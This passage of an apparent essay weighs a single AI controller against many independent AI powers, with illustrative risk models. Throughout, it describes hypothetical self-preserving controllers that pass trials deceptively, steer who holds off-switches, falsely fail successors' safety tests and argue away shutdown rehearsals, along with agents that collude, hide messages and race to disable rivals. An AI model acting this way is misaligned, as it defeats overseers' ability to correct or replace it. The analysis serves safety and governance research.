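A patient controller could also influence who became a key-holder. If holders served for ten years, it would see twenty sets in its first two centuries. It could give good advice to candidates it favoured and be less helpful to the others, without threatening anyone.

### Separated powers inside the controller

Builders could instead divide the agent into separate systems. One might watch for dangerous weapons, another decide how to respond, and a third command the robots. A faulty decision-maker could then defend itself only if the system commanding the robots cooperated. Rost suggests that several AI systems with different objectives, each checking the others, might address the problem of a single point of failure.

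Dividing power among three AI decision-makers works only if the others disagree when one goes wrong. If the same developers trained all three in the same way, they might share the fault. They might also protect one another, as some current models have done in experiments when another model faced shutdown. A decision-maker with a self-preservation drive could make the others so reliant on its forecasts that they rarely had grounds to refuse it.

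If the parts were fully independent, with different aims and real power to block one another, they could deadlock in an emergency or fight. The builders would then have recreated, on a smaller scale, the rivalry that the controller was supposed to end. They could avoid this by giving a human court the final say in disputes between the parts, provided that the system commanding the robots obeyed the court.

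### Trial periods and staged handover

Goertzel says it would be important to get a feel for how the AI Nanny works in practice before giving it too much power. A trial would expose clumsy errors, but it would be a poor test of an agent that knew it was on trial. Suppose that 10 per cent of candidate controllers are misaligned, and that 80 per cent of these recognise the trial and behave well. The other misaligned candidates fail, and all the aligned ones pass. A candidate that passes still has about an 8 per cent chance of being misaligned, only slightly less than the 10 per cent before the trial. If only 10 per cent of the misaligned candidates recognised the trial, that chance would be about 1 per cent.

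The trial could continue after launch through regular rehearsals. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that a power to stop that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". People could switch the controller off in one region for a week each year, which would test the switch, give local officials practice in governing, and keep *L* down. But the controller would have little to lose from a shutdown it knew would last only a week, so its compliance would be weak evidence that it would accept a permanent one. It could also argue, perhaps correctly, that each rehearsal put lives at risk, and eventually persuade officials to reduce the rehearsals to a formality.

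A staged handover gives the controller a little power at a time. The controller might first advise governments, then run the surveillance network, then block shipments of weapon parts, and only later command armed robots. At each stage, people would check how well it was working and whether they could still take its powers back. This lets them find faults while they can still reverse mistakes, so proposing a staged handover would have been a better reply than "Oops" to the critic who feared a fatal flaw.

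An agent's behaviour in the early stages gives the least evidence of whether it will accept correction once it holds supreme power, because an agent that people can easily overpower has a strong reason to comply even if it intends to resist later. The critical stage is probably the transfer of armed force. Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) note in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that the military infrastructure a first AI would use to stop rival AIs would also help it prevent people and governments from switching it off. Builders could stop before this stage and keep armed force under human command, but a self-preserving controller might then wait for a war or an epidemic and ask for the remaining powers as an emergency measure.

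Turchin and colleagues also discuss weaker versions of the AI Nanny. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence of its own that enforces a ban on self-improving AI. They hope for a system strong enough to control dangerous research but weak enough for people to control. This balance may not last long, because the system would have to keep up with the most capable AI that anyone might build in secret.

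### A successor in waiting

A successor that could take over at once would reduce people's dependence on the agent. If it cut *L* from 60 to 10, they could act when they thought misalignment was 10 per cent likely, instead of waiting until they thought it was 60 per cent likely. Threats by the holder of an off-switch would also be less frightening, since stopping the machine would no longer leave the world defenceless.

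A self-preserving controller would have reason to obstruct a successor with different goals. It could give the successor outdated information or falsely report that the successor had failed its safety tests. Builders could reduce these risks by having separate teams develop the successor and giving it its own sensors, though it might still inherit mistakes that both teams had made.

It would be difficult to decide how strong to make a successor to the controller. If the successor could overpower the controller, the world would have two rivals for supreme power, and the controller might strike first. If the successor were unable to do so, it could take over only with the controller's consent. People could keep the successor switched off until they needed it, but then they would have to start it and bring it up to date during a crisis.

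People might also keep a human reserve of inspectors, engineers and soldiers trained to guard the most dangerous weapons and laboratories for a few months. The reserve would be slower and less capable than a machine, and it would let some threats through. But it would only have to govern the world until engineers had repaired the controller or prepared its replacement. The controller could still argue against the reserve every year by truthfully pointing out that it was expensive and had never been needed.

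## The catastrophic risks of decentralised systems

If nobody builds a central controller, or if people permanently remove one, the world is left with many independent powers. This removes the risk of a supreme agent that refuses to step down, but the powers may be unable to stop one another from taking actions that endanger them all. Capable AI systems add several new ways for this to happen.

### Four problems and some protections

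Bostrom lists four coordination problems that a world with many powers at the top may be unable to solve:

- arms races, which are expensive even if no war follows and could end in extinction if the weapons are destructive enough;
- a race to colonise space, in which competing colonists burn up resources that everyone could have shared, as the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts will happen without a singleton;
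- extreme inequality, if one state, group or person gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm or dispossess everyone else;
- harmful evolution, in which competition favours ways of life that nobody would have chosen.

In both arms races and the race for space, all the competitors would be better off if they all held back, but each fears what the others will gain if it holds back alone. Extreme inequality is different because it can end a decentralised system. Bostrom notes that whoever gained an extreme lead might form a singleton, and that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly. Harmful evolution includes the selection of self-preserving machines.

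Division also protects people, because rivals, emigration and the example of better-run countries limit the harm that a bad government can do. These protections work well against local misgovernment but poorly against dangers that cross every border, because they need time and somebody outside the disaster. If a government ruins its farms, its neighbours can take in refugees and learn from the mistake, but if a laboratory releases a pathogen that spreads everywhere, no country is left outside to help or set an example. Bostrom adds that a good singleton might keep a variety of societies within it to preserve some of these benefits, and that trying to impose a singleton on well-armed rivals could itself be dangerous.

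### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey because a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not have kept the secret for long or removed all the glass from the world, and a few people in every large population would have used the knowledge.

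His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably prevent individuals and small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems when states' vital security interests are at stake.
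- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He distinguishes four ways a technology could cause it.

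| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Very reliable policing in every country |
| Powerful states gain by using a destructive technology | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Strong global governance |
| Very many people gain by each doing a little harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Strong global governance, and sometimes policing |
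| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, or luck |

The hidden danger gives little support to the case for a controller, because Bostrom defines it as a danger that even well-coordinated people would have accepted by mistake. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo thermonuclear test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A controller could make the same kind of error on behalf of the whole world.

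The danger from small groups gives much more support to central control, because almost every attempt would have to be stopped. Suppose anyone could make a pathogen that would kill billions, and one person in a million would release it. In a population of eight billion, that is 8,000 people. If each tried once, a police force that stopped 99.9 per cent of attempts would still let about eight through. To keep the chance of even one success to 1 per cent, it could miss only about one attempt in 800,000.

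Bostrom argues that changing people's motives would help only a little. Nobody knows how many destructive people it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology, so he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Suppose the number needed is between one and 1,000, and so is the number of people willing to do it. Halving the number willing lowers the chance that there are enough of them by log 2/log 1,000, or about 10 percentage points. If the range runs up to a million, the reduction is about 5 points. Bostrom's rough figure for the reduction in risk is 5 or 10 per cent.

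In his most extreme example of prevention, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI programs interpret the recordings, and human officers deal with anything suspicious. He estimates that this would cost about $140 a person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output. Building the system would take many years, but a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He therefore considers building it in advance and keeping it mostly unused, though he accepts that even this could make oppression more likely.

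Bostrom's hypothesis alone doesn't justify a controller. He calls its truth an open question, although he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He doesn't conclude that surveillance and global governance would be worth their dangers, and he warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might end political progress. He also has only narrow powers in mind, enough to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to settle the few disputes between states that could devastate civilisation. Police forces and a treaty organisation might do both, perhaps with AI systems as tools. The argument for a controller needs the further premises that human institutions could never be reliable enough and that a single artificial agent would be.

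### Objections to the hypothesis

Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, bombs, poisons, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that policies designed around unlikely extremes may turn out badly. His first point also counts against Goertzel's case for an AI Nanny, which relies partly on the premise that individuals and groups can do ever more damage with fewer resources. It is weaker against Bostrom, since a single discovery could create a danger without any earlier trend. But without a trend, anyone who thinks such a discovery is likely needs other evidence.

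*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that it isn't clear why we must assume continued technological development. The risk depends heavily on how few such people there are. If only one person in a billion would release the pathogen, the world contains eight of them instead of 8,000, and the police could fail to stop one attempt in about 800 and still keep the chance of disaster at 1 per cent, which ordinary institutions might manage. Bostrom thinks a general halt to technological development would be unrealistic and could itself amount to an existential catastrophe, but he favours slowing the most dangerous research and speeding up protective research.

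The astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks the image of the urn makes invention look too random. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes mapping how technologies depend on one another, so that people can find the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. He points out that a good mechanic doesn't have to monitor all of a car's tens of thousands of parts to know which are likely to fail. Such a map would let governments watch a few laboratories instead of everybody. It would also help would-be destroyers find dangerous technologies, so its makers might have to keep parts of it secret.

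Ćirković also argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people whom surveillance is supposed to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death. If Ćirković is right, worldwide policing might enlarge the apocalyptic residual. However, the calculation that makes reducing the residual a weak remedy also applies here. If surveillance doubled the number of destructive people but stopped nearly all of them, it could still reduce the danger considerably.

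Other critics worry more about Bostrom's remedy than about his diagnosis. *Existential security* (Hobson and Corry, 2023) treats the hypothesis as a dramatic example of how uncritical thinking about security can lead to surveillance of the whole planet and pre-emptive policing of tiny details of life. Bostrom acknowledges those dangers but leaves them largely out of his analysis, so his paper can't show that the remedy would make the world safer overall.

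### Races that reward cutting safety

A race to build advanced AI is a coordination problem that already has some of the features Bostrom describes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that if the United States races China to build machines more capable than people, the United States might lose, the race might start a war, or humanity might lose control of the machines, whichever country built them first.

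Rendall and colleagues describe several ways in which a race could start a war. It could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt weaker states to let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't easily measure an AI system's abilities, so both sides might go to war believing they would win. A hidden cyberattack might also have already crippled either side's forces. And a state that expected a rival to gain a decisive lead might strike before that happened. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat attempts to neutralise a nuclear deterrent, but fear of such an attempt might be enough to make a government act.

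An invented example with two equally able developers illustrates the temptation to neglect safety. The first to finish gains 100. If both are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the winner's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A developer that rushes has an 80 per cent chance of beating a careful rival, but its system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A disaster wipes out the gain and harms both developers. The table gives a developer's expected result for two sizes of harm.

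| | Disaster costs each developer 100 | Disaster costs each developer 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 47 | 39 |
| It rushes, its rival is careful | 64 | 30 |
| It is careful, its rival rushes | 11 | −22 |
| Both rush | 35 | −5 |

If the loss from a disaster is 100, each developer does better by rushing whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both been careful. If the loss is 500, a developer does better by being careful if it expects its rival to be careful, but by rushing if it expects its rival to rush. On these figures, rushing is better against a careful rival only if the loss is below about 360, but against a rival that rushes it is better up to almost 1,600. Two developers who both take the danger seriously might therefore race because neither trusts the other.

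Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had found a 1 per cent chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that another ten years of study would settle the matter. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead with the test because they feared that Hitler might not wait.

An existing controller could stop such races. Until one exists, the prospect of building it makes the races worse, because whoever builds the first controller chooses its goals, and that is a far larger prize than a market. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke China into racing by trying to get there first.

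### Conflict, miscoordination and collusion

Even if each company developed its AI systems safely, those systems could still be unsafe when they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act together. For example, two systems that run neighbouring power grids might both aim to prevent a blackout, but each might wait for the other to supply extra electricity. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals do avoidable damage to one another, as when two military systems each treat the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate even though people were relying on them to compete or to check one another.

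*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites market experiments in which agents built on language models divided up products or competed less without being told to. Each agent successfully pursued its assigned goal, and the harm came from how they interacted. Testing the agents one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them. The agents can also hide messages to one another in prices, timing or product descriptions.

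Pierucci and colleagues want to change agents' incentives through published rules, monitoring, rewards and penalties. Suppose that colluding gains an agent 8 units and that inspectors catch it one time in five. Any fine above 40 then makes collusion a losing strategy on average. If hidden messages cut detection to one time in fifty, the fine must exceed 400. Somebody must also be able to impose the fine. A national regulator can fine companies, but nobody can reliably fine great powers, so military agents are harder to govern than shopping agents.

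A controller could reduce conflict and miscoordination by giving every system the same orders. Collusion could still arise among its own parts.

### Many limited agents acting as one

The danger might also come from a group whose members all look harmless. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, December 2025) discusses the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that have general intelligence only as a group.

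A group of agents can produce a financial report that none of its members could produce alone. One agent divides up the job, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to analyse them. The first agent then combines the results. Cheap specialised agents often make more economic sense than one expensive general system, and shared communication standards let agents find and hire one another. Companies could therefore assemble a patchwork AGI piece by piece without meaning to.

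There might be no clear moment when a group of agents becomes more capable than any of its members. The group's abilities could grow slowly, or they could jump when somebody introduced better software for assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that regularly solve problems no member could solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. Their proposed defences include markets cut off from both the open internet and real financial systems, safety requirements for each agent, monitoring of the whole network, and regulation. Combining these defences helps if they have different weaknesses, because one can then stop a problem that another misses.

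A patchwork AGI could be built in a decentralised way and still behave like a single power. As with Drexler's separate services, this depends on whether some part of the network plans for the whole. A market in which agents buy one another's services need not contain such a planner, but a network that depends on one coordinating program might. If that network ran enough of the economy and the armed forces, the program would be a controller that nobody had decided to build. It would also be hard to switch off, because thousands of companies would own the parts and none of them could shut down the whole network.

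METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many supposedly isolated agents had acted together in the July break-in at Hugging Face. The number of running programs is therefore not a safe measure of the number of independent powers, especially when the programs are copies of one model.

Copies of a model can have different instructions, memories and owners, and two copies that negotiate for rival firms may bargain hard against each other. But they share whatever dispositions their training produced, so they may all fail in the same unusual situation, or all respond to the same call to cooperate. Tomašev and colleagues count this similarity as an advantage, because agents in a group that share a base model are less likely to work at cross purposes, but it is a weakness when people rely on the agents to check one another.

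The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer an argument for having many agents. They suppose that each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AGI takes over, people have a 10 per cent chance of a good ruler. If there are a great many, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and people may survive by forming alliances with them, much as small states do. This assumes that each agent's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. With twenty independently built agents, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. If the twenty are copies of four independently built models, it is 34 per cent. If they are all copies of one model, it is 10 per cent, the same as for a single ruler.

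Copies of an agent should count as independent only to the extent that they would oppose one another when it mattered. An inspector could test this by letting one copy try to seize the others' resources and seeing whether they resisted or joined in. Agents from different companies might also fail this test if the companies had trained them on similar data with similar methods.

### Losing influence without a takeover

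People could also lose control of their future even if no agent tried to take it from them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served human interests partly because they needed people. Companies needed workers and customers, governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a religion could spread only if people took it up. As AI systems replace people in these roles, the incentive to serve human interests weakens.

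A government that gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its people educated, healthy and reasonably content. If automated firms come to supply the revenue and robots do the work of the police, the government could neglect its citizens without becoming poorer or weaker. Citizens could still vote, but they could no longer back their votes with strikes, and officials might rely on AI advice that few voters understood.

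Kulveit and colleagues think such losses could reinforce one another. Companies with more economic power can influence laws and public opinion, and changes in opinion can then make further automation seem normal. Competition makes this process difficult to stop. A firm that insists on human managers may lose business to a faster firm without them, and a country that keeps human officers in every military decision may fear a rival that doesn't. Each firm and country could act sensibly in its own situation, yet together they could produce a world that almost nobody wanted.

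One reply is that people would still own the machines and could live on the income. That would protect them as long as courts and governments upheld their property rights, but those institutions would have less reason to do so once they could function without the owners. A more promising reply is that voters could demand limits early, while they still had bargaining power. The gradual process also gives warning signs, such as a falling share of income from work, whereas a sudden seizure of power might give none.

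A central controller would not automatically prevent this kind of loss, since people could come to depend on it just as completely. It could stop competition from speeding up the loss if its goals included preserving human influence. If they did not, people would lose their influence more quickly, and to a single agent.

### Whether many powers would stay many

A decentralised system may be only a stage on the way to a singleton. In 2005, Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one. He pointed to the growth of political units from bands and chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations, and to technologies such as surveillance that might make central control easier. He also noted that cryptography might make it harder.

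Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model one way in which it could happen. Their work appears to have circulated only as a draft posted for comment, so their figures are best read as illustrations. They assume AGIs that seek power, and ask whether the first one can disable the second before the second has protected itself. The answer depends on three lengths of time:

- the attack time, AT, which the first agent needs to prepare and carry out an attack;
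- the defence time, DT, which the second agent needs to prepare and carry out its defence;
- the lag, LT, by which the second agent starts behind the first.

Both agents first spend the same time, TT, developing the capacity to attack or defend. The first can attack at TT + AT, and the second is safe at LT + TT + DT. Since TT appears in both, it makes no difference, and the first agent wins when

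AT < LT + DT.

The lag gives the attacker an advantage. Even if defence is quicker than attack, the second agent may begin too late.

In one example, the attack time (AT) averages 30 days, the defence time (DT) 3 and the lag (LT) 15. (The draft gives no unit, so days are only for convenience.) Each follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 days for the attack and the lag and 1 day for the defence. The first agent wins if LT + DT − AT is above zero. This difference averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, and its standard deviation is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.36 days, so zero is 2.75 standard deviations above the average. The first agent therefore has about a 0.3 per cent chance of winning, and several powers almost certainly survive.

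The result is sensitive to the inputs. The table adds another of their examples and two variations on this one.

| Lag (days) | Attack time (days) | Defence time (days) | Chance that one agent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 ± 3 | 6 ± 1 | 3 ± 1 | Almost 100% |
| 15 ± 3 | 30 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 0.3% |
| 15 ± 3 | 15 ± 3 | 3 ± 1 | 75% |
| 15 ± 10 | 30 ± 10 | 3 ± 1 | 20% |

Halving the attack time makes a single winner likely. Greater uncertainty about the attack time and the lag, with the same averages, raises the chance of a single winner from 0.3 per cent to 20 per cent. Nobody knows these quantities to within a few days, so a confident prediction that a single winner will or won't emerge would be unjustified.

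Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue provisionally that the lag and the defence time will each probably exceed the attack time, and that either condition would be enough for the first agent to win. Their argument about defence draws on computer security research. If a program has 100 flaws and the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker will use. With enough effort, though, a defender can repair nearly all the flaws, and then defence has the advantage. They also note that more competing projects would shorten the lag, while sudden jumps in ability could lengthen it.

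An agent that could win may still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It should attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If severe retaliation by its rivals lowered the value of failure to −100, it would need a chance above 80 per cent. Having more rivals also discourages an attack, because the attacker must defeat all of them to rule alone. An agent that doesn't know whether it is ahead has another reason to defend itself first.

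Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest raising the penalty for failed attacks, improving defences and leaving agents unsure who leads. They prefer a world with many AGIs because they tentatively think people are less likely to lose all power in it, but they accept that long wars between machines could make it more dangerous. They add that encouraging more projects would shorten the lag, but would also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build power-seeking AGI at all, or to find and disable it.

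The model leaves out bargaining. The paper argues that a weaker agent would have no reason to make concessions, because the stronger one could take them and attack later. It allows that the stronger agent might keep an agreement if it had much to gain from trade, and several powers could then survive. If the model is right, however, the world could end up with a controller even if people refuse to build one. That controller would have come to power by disabling its rivals, and nobody would have designed it to accept correction.

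### Coordination without a ruler

Independent powers can sometimes solve their problems by agreement. Agreements between states have reduced the risk of nuclear war, though they haven't removed it. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them. Bostrom gives part of the credit to treaties and other efforts to stop the weapons spreading. But he stresses that this success was limited, because both superpowers recognised the danger and still kept most of their weapons throughout the Cold War.

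The example of the two developers suggests that if both think an AI disaster would be bad enough, neither needs a ruler to force it to be careful, but an agreement would have to let each check that the other is being careful too. If they care much more about winning, the agreement would also have to make rushing unprofitable. AI might help with the checking, and Rendall and colleagues mention that it could help monitor arms control agreements.

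The events of 2026 were an early test, with mixed results. In February, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. A developer in the table would make the same choice if it expected its rival to rush. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. He committed Anthropic to the evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

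Later that month, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused the training of its latest models after its agents had probed US government websites. A company may therefore stop voluntarily when its own system has an obvious fault, but this doesn't show that it would stop because of a danger its rivals denied. On 29 September the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors, but it has no legal force. Axios reported that the United States and China had also agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence.

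These steps show that rivals can quickly agree to inspections and talks, but none of them yet requires a company or a government to give up a lead. States could strengthen enforcement without an artificial ruler by creating an inspectorate with limited powers over the largest AI projects. If the inspectorate could overrule every state on any question, it would be the highest agency in a singleton, although people would run it. An inspectorate with narrower powers would leave the world decentralised, but it would have to find secret projects in countries that could refuse to let its inspectors in.

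## How the drive changes the comparison between one controller and many

Independent powers can agree on inspections and talks, but every year they run some risk of a war, a pathogen or a race that ends in catastrophe. Most of the risk from a controller comes from a single decision, because people choose its goals once and may be unable to change them later. A self-preservation drive makes a bad choice of goals harder to undo. Whether that is a reason not to build a controller depends on how likely people are to choose badly and how dangerous it would be to leave power divided.

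### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, not an estimate, and all its figures are invented. Let *q* be the probability that a controller has catastrophic goals, and *c* the probability that people correct such a controller in time. The risk from building a controller is then

*q*(1 − *c*).

Let *h* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe in a decentralised world. Over *T* years, the risk from leaving the world decentralised is

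1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ.

Suppose that *h* is 0.2 per cent a year, which gives the decentralised world an 18 per cent risk of catastrophe over a century, and that *q*, the chance that the controller is bad, is 30 per cent. If *c*, the chance that people would correct a bad controller, is 80 per cent, the controller's risk is 6 per cent, a third of the decentralised world's. If a self-preservation drive cuts *c* to 10 per cent, the controller's risk rises to 27 per cent, one and a half times the decentralised world's. The two risks are equal when *c* is about 40 per cent.

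The table gives the lowest chance of correction at which a controller is as safe as a decentralised world over a century.

| Yearly risk in a decentralised world | Risk over a century | If *q* = 10% | If *q* = 30% | If *q* = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 5% | 68% | 84% |
| 0.2% | 18% | None needed | 40% | 70% |
| 0.5% | 39% | None needed | None needed | 34% |
| 1% | 63% | None needed | None needed | None needed |

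If the decentralised risk is greater than *q*, the controller is safer even if nobody can ever correct it, because its goals are catastrophic only with probability *q*. Somebody who expects a 1 per cent risk every year from independent powers therefore has no reason, in this model, to reject a controller because of the drive. If the decentralised risk is low enough, even a controller that people can usually correct is the worse choice. The drive reverses the choice only between these extremes, which are yearly risks of about 0.06 and 0.31 per cent when *q* is 30 per cent and the drive cuts *c* from 80 to 10 per cent.

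Builders won't know in advance whether their controller has the drive. On the same figures, they should prefer the decentralised world if they think a controller with catastrophic goals is more than 58 per cent likely to have it. The probability for controllers in general is less relevant, since only a bad controller needs correcting. It may also be lower than the probability for bad controllers, because they have more reason to resist correction than good ones do.

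The decentralised risk passes 30 per cent after about 178 years, so the controller is the safer choice over any longer period, whatever the value of *c*. This assumes that a controller with good goals stays good for ever. If there were also a 0.2 per cent chance each year that its goals would drift disastrously or that a usurper would seize it, the controller would be more dangerous than the decentralised world over any period.

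In the model, all catastrophes are also equally bad. Bostrom's definition of devastation includes disasters from which survivors could recover, whereas a misaligned controller with the drive might rule permanently. If permanent misrule is twice as bad as an average disaster among independent powers, the required chance of correction rises from 40 to 70 per cent. If the misaligned controller would only govern badly, and that is half as bad as such a disaster, central control is the better choice whatever the value of *c*.

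### Correct and mistaken removals

If people correct the controller by switching it off and going back to many powers, those powers face their usual risk for the rest of the century. With an early shutdown, including this risk raises the total risk of choosing a controller that people can correct 80 per cent of the time from 6 to about 10 per cent. It also raises the chance of correction at which the two options are equally risky from 40 to 48 per cent.

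People may also remove a controller that has good goals, either by mistake or because somebody wants its power. Let *w* be the probability that this happens, and *x* the probability that a catastrophe follows. This adds

(1 − *q*)*wx*

to the controller's risk. A self-preservation drive lowers *w*, and to that extent it protects people as well as the machine.

For example, the drive might cut the chance of a wrongful removal from 20 to 2 per cent. If such a removal returned people to the decentralised world, with its 18 per cent risk, making it less likely would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. The drive would still add 21 points by making a bad controller harder to correct. Even if every wrongful removal led to a catastrophe, because a usurper would command the machine's robots, the reduction would be less than 13 points.

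The drive makes people safer overall when *q* is below about 20 per cent if wrongful removal is always catastrophic, or below about 4.5 per cent if wrongful removal only returns people to the decentralised world. Builders who are very confident about the controller's goals might therefore install the drive deliberately. Overconfident builders would be the most likely to do this, and their controllers would be among those that most needed correcting.

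A more selective disposition would be better than a general drive. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* discusses Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, under which Claude is to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A controller with a similar rule might defy a usurper and still accept lawful correction. If it blocked 90 per cent of wrongful removals and only 10 per cent of justified corrections, *w* would fall from 20 to 2 per cent and *c* from 80 to 72 per cent. The lower chance of correction would add 2.4 points of risk, compared with the 21 points from a general drive.

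The figure for justified corrections is the weak point, because it has to hold for a controller with catastrophic goals. Such a controller might sincerely regard its overseers as the usurpers. If it blocked 90 per cent of all attempts, *c* would be 8 per cent and the rule would work much like a general drive.

### If the many also want to survive

The comparison so far has assumed that only the controller has the drive. But if developers' methods produced it in a controller, similar methods would probably produce it in the powerful agents of a decentralised world. Hendrycks expects competition among such agents to strengthen it. If the drive in these agents raised the yearly risk from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, the risk over a century would be 39 per cent, and even a controller that nobody could correct would be safer than decentralisation.

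If both the controller and the independent powers have the drive, a controller with a 10 per cent chance of correction is as dangerous as a decentralised world with a yearly risk of 0.31 per cent. The drive therefore reverses the original choice only if it raises the yearly risk among independent powers by less than about 0.11 percentage points. An argument against a controller based only on its wish to survive is incomplete, because the drive also affects the risk among independent powers.

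Decentralisation can make individual agents harder to stop. In *Is Decentralized AI Safer?*, Clifton, Blythman and Tulusan (2022) discuss organisations that manage their money and their members' votes on a blockchain, a shared record kept on many computers. An AI could run such an organisation without any people. It could sell what it produced and buy data and computing power, and the network's security would make it difficult to shut down. Clifton and colleagues, whose company funds decentralised AI projects, add that people might also be unable to shut down an AGI on a company's own servers. They also warn that one person can control many anonymous accounts, so a network that looks decentralised may have a single owner.

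However, an agent that wants to survive is also easier to deter. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, imagines that people and AIs agree on rules in advance, and that the other AIs punish or eliminate any AI that breaks them. Since no AI wants to be switched off, each has a reason to avoid extreme actions. A central controller has no equals to threaten it this way. If the threat halved the yearly risk to 0.1 per cent, the decentralised world would have a 10 per cent risk over a century, well below the 27 per cent of a self-preserving controller.

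Deterrence works only if the others can detect a violation, identify the culprit and still strike back after an attack. The drive can also lead an agent to strike first if it expects an attack. The drive could therefore raise or lower *h*, depending on how quickly attacks succeed and how well the agents can observe one another.

### One aligned system among ten

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also compare one ruler with many, in a thought experiment where each new AGI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 65 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single ruler or for ten perfectly correlated systems. If the ten systems are equally likely to be independent or perfectly correlated, the chance is about 38 per cent.

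Future systems may be closer to the correlated case. The essay *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* argues that developers will probably explore only a tiny corner of possible designs, because computing is expensive and new models build on old ones, and that the first superintelligence will probably be a recognisable descendant of present models such as Claude. With or without correlation, an average of one system in ten is aligned, but correlation makes extreme results more likely. People might get ten good systems at once, but they are less likely to find one good system among nine bad ones.

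One aligned system may not be enough, in any case. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write of a critical mass, without saying how large it would have to be. The answer decides the argument:

| Aligned systems needed | Chance that ten independent systems include that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.2% |

Ten systems are a better choice than a single ruler if people need only one or two of them to be aligned, but a worse choice if they need three. Adding more systems makes the result more predictable, but not always better. Among a hundred independent systems, the chance that at least five are aligned is 98 per cent, but the chance that at least 20 are is only 0.2 per cent. People should therefore prefer many systems if a tenth of them being aligned is enough to protect humanity, but a single ruler if it takes a fifth.

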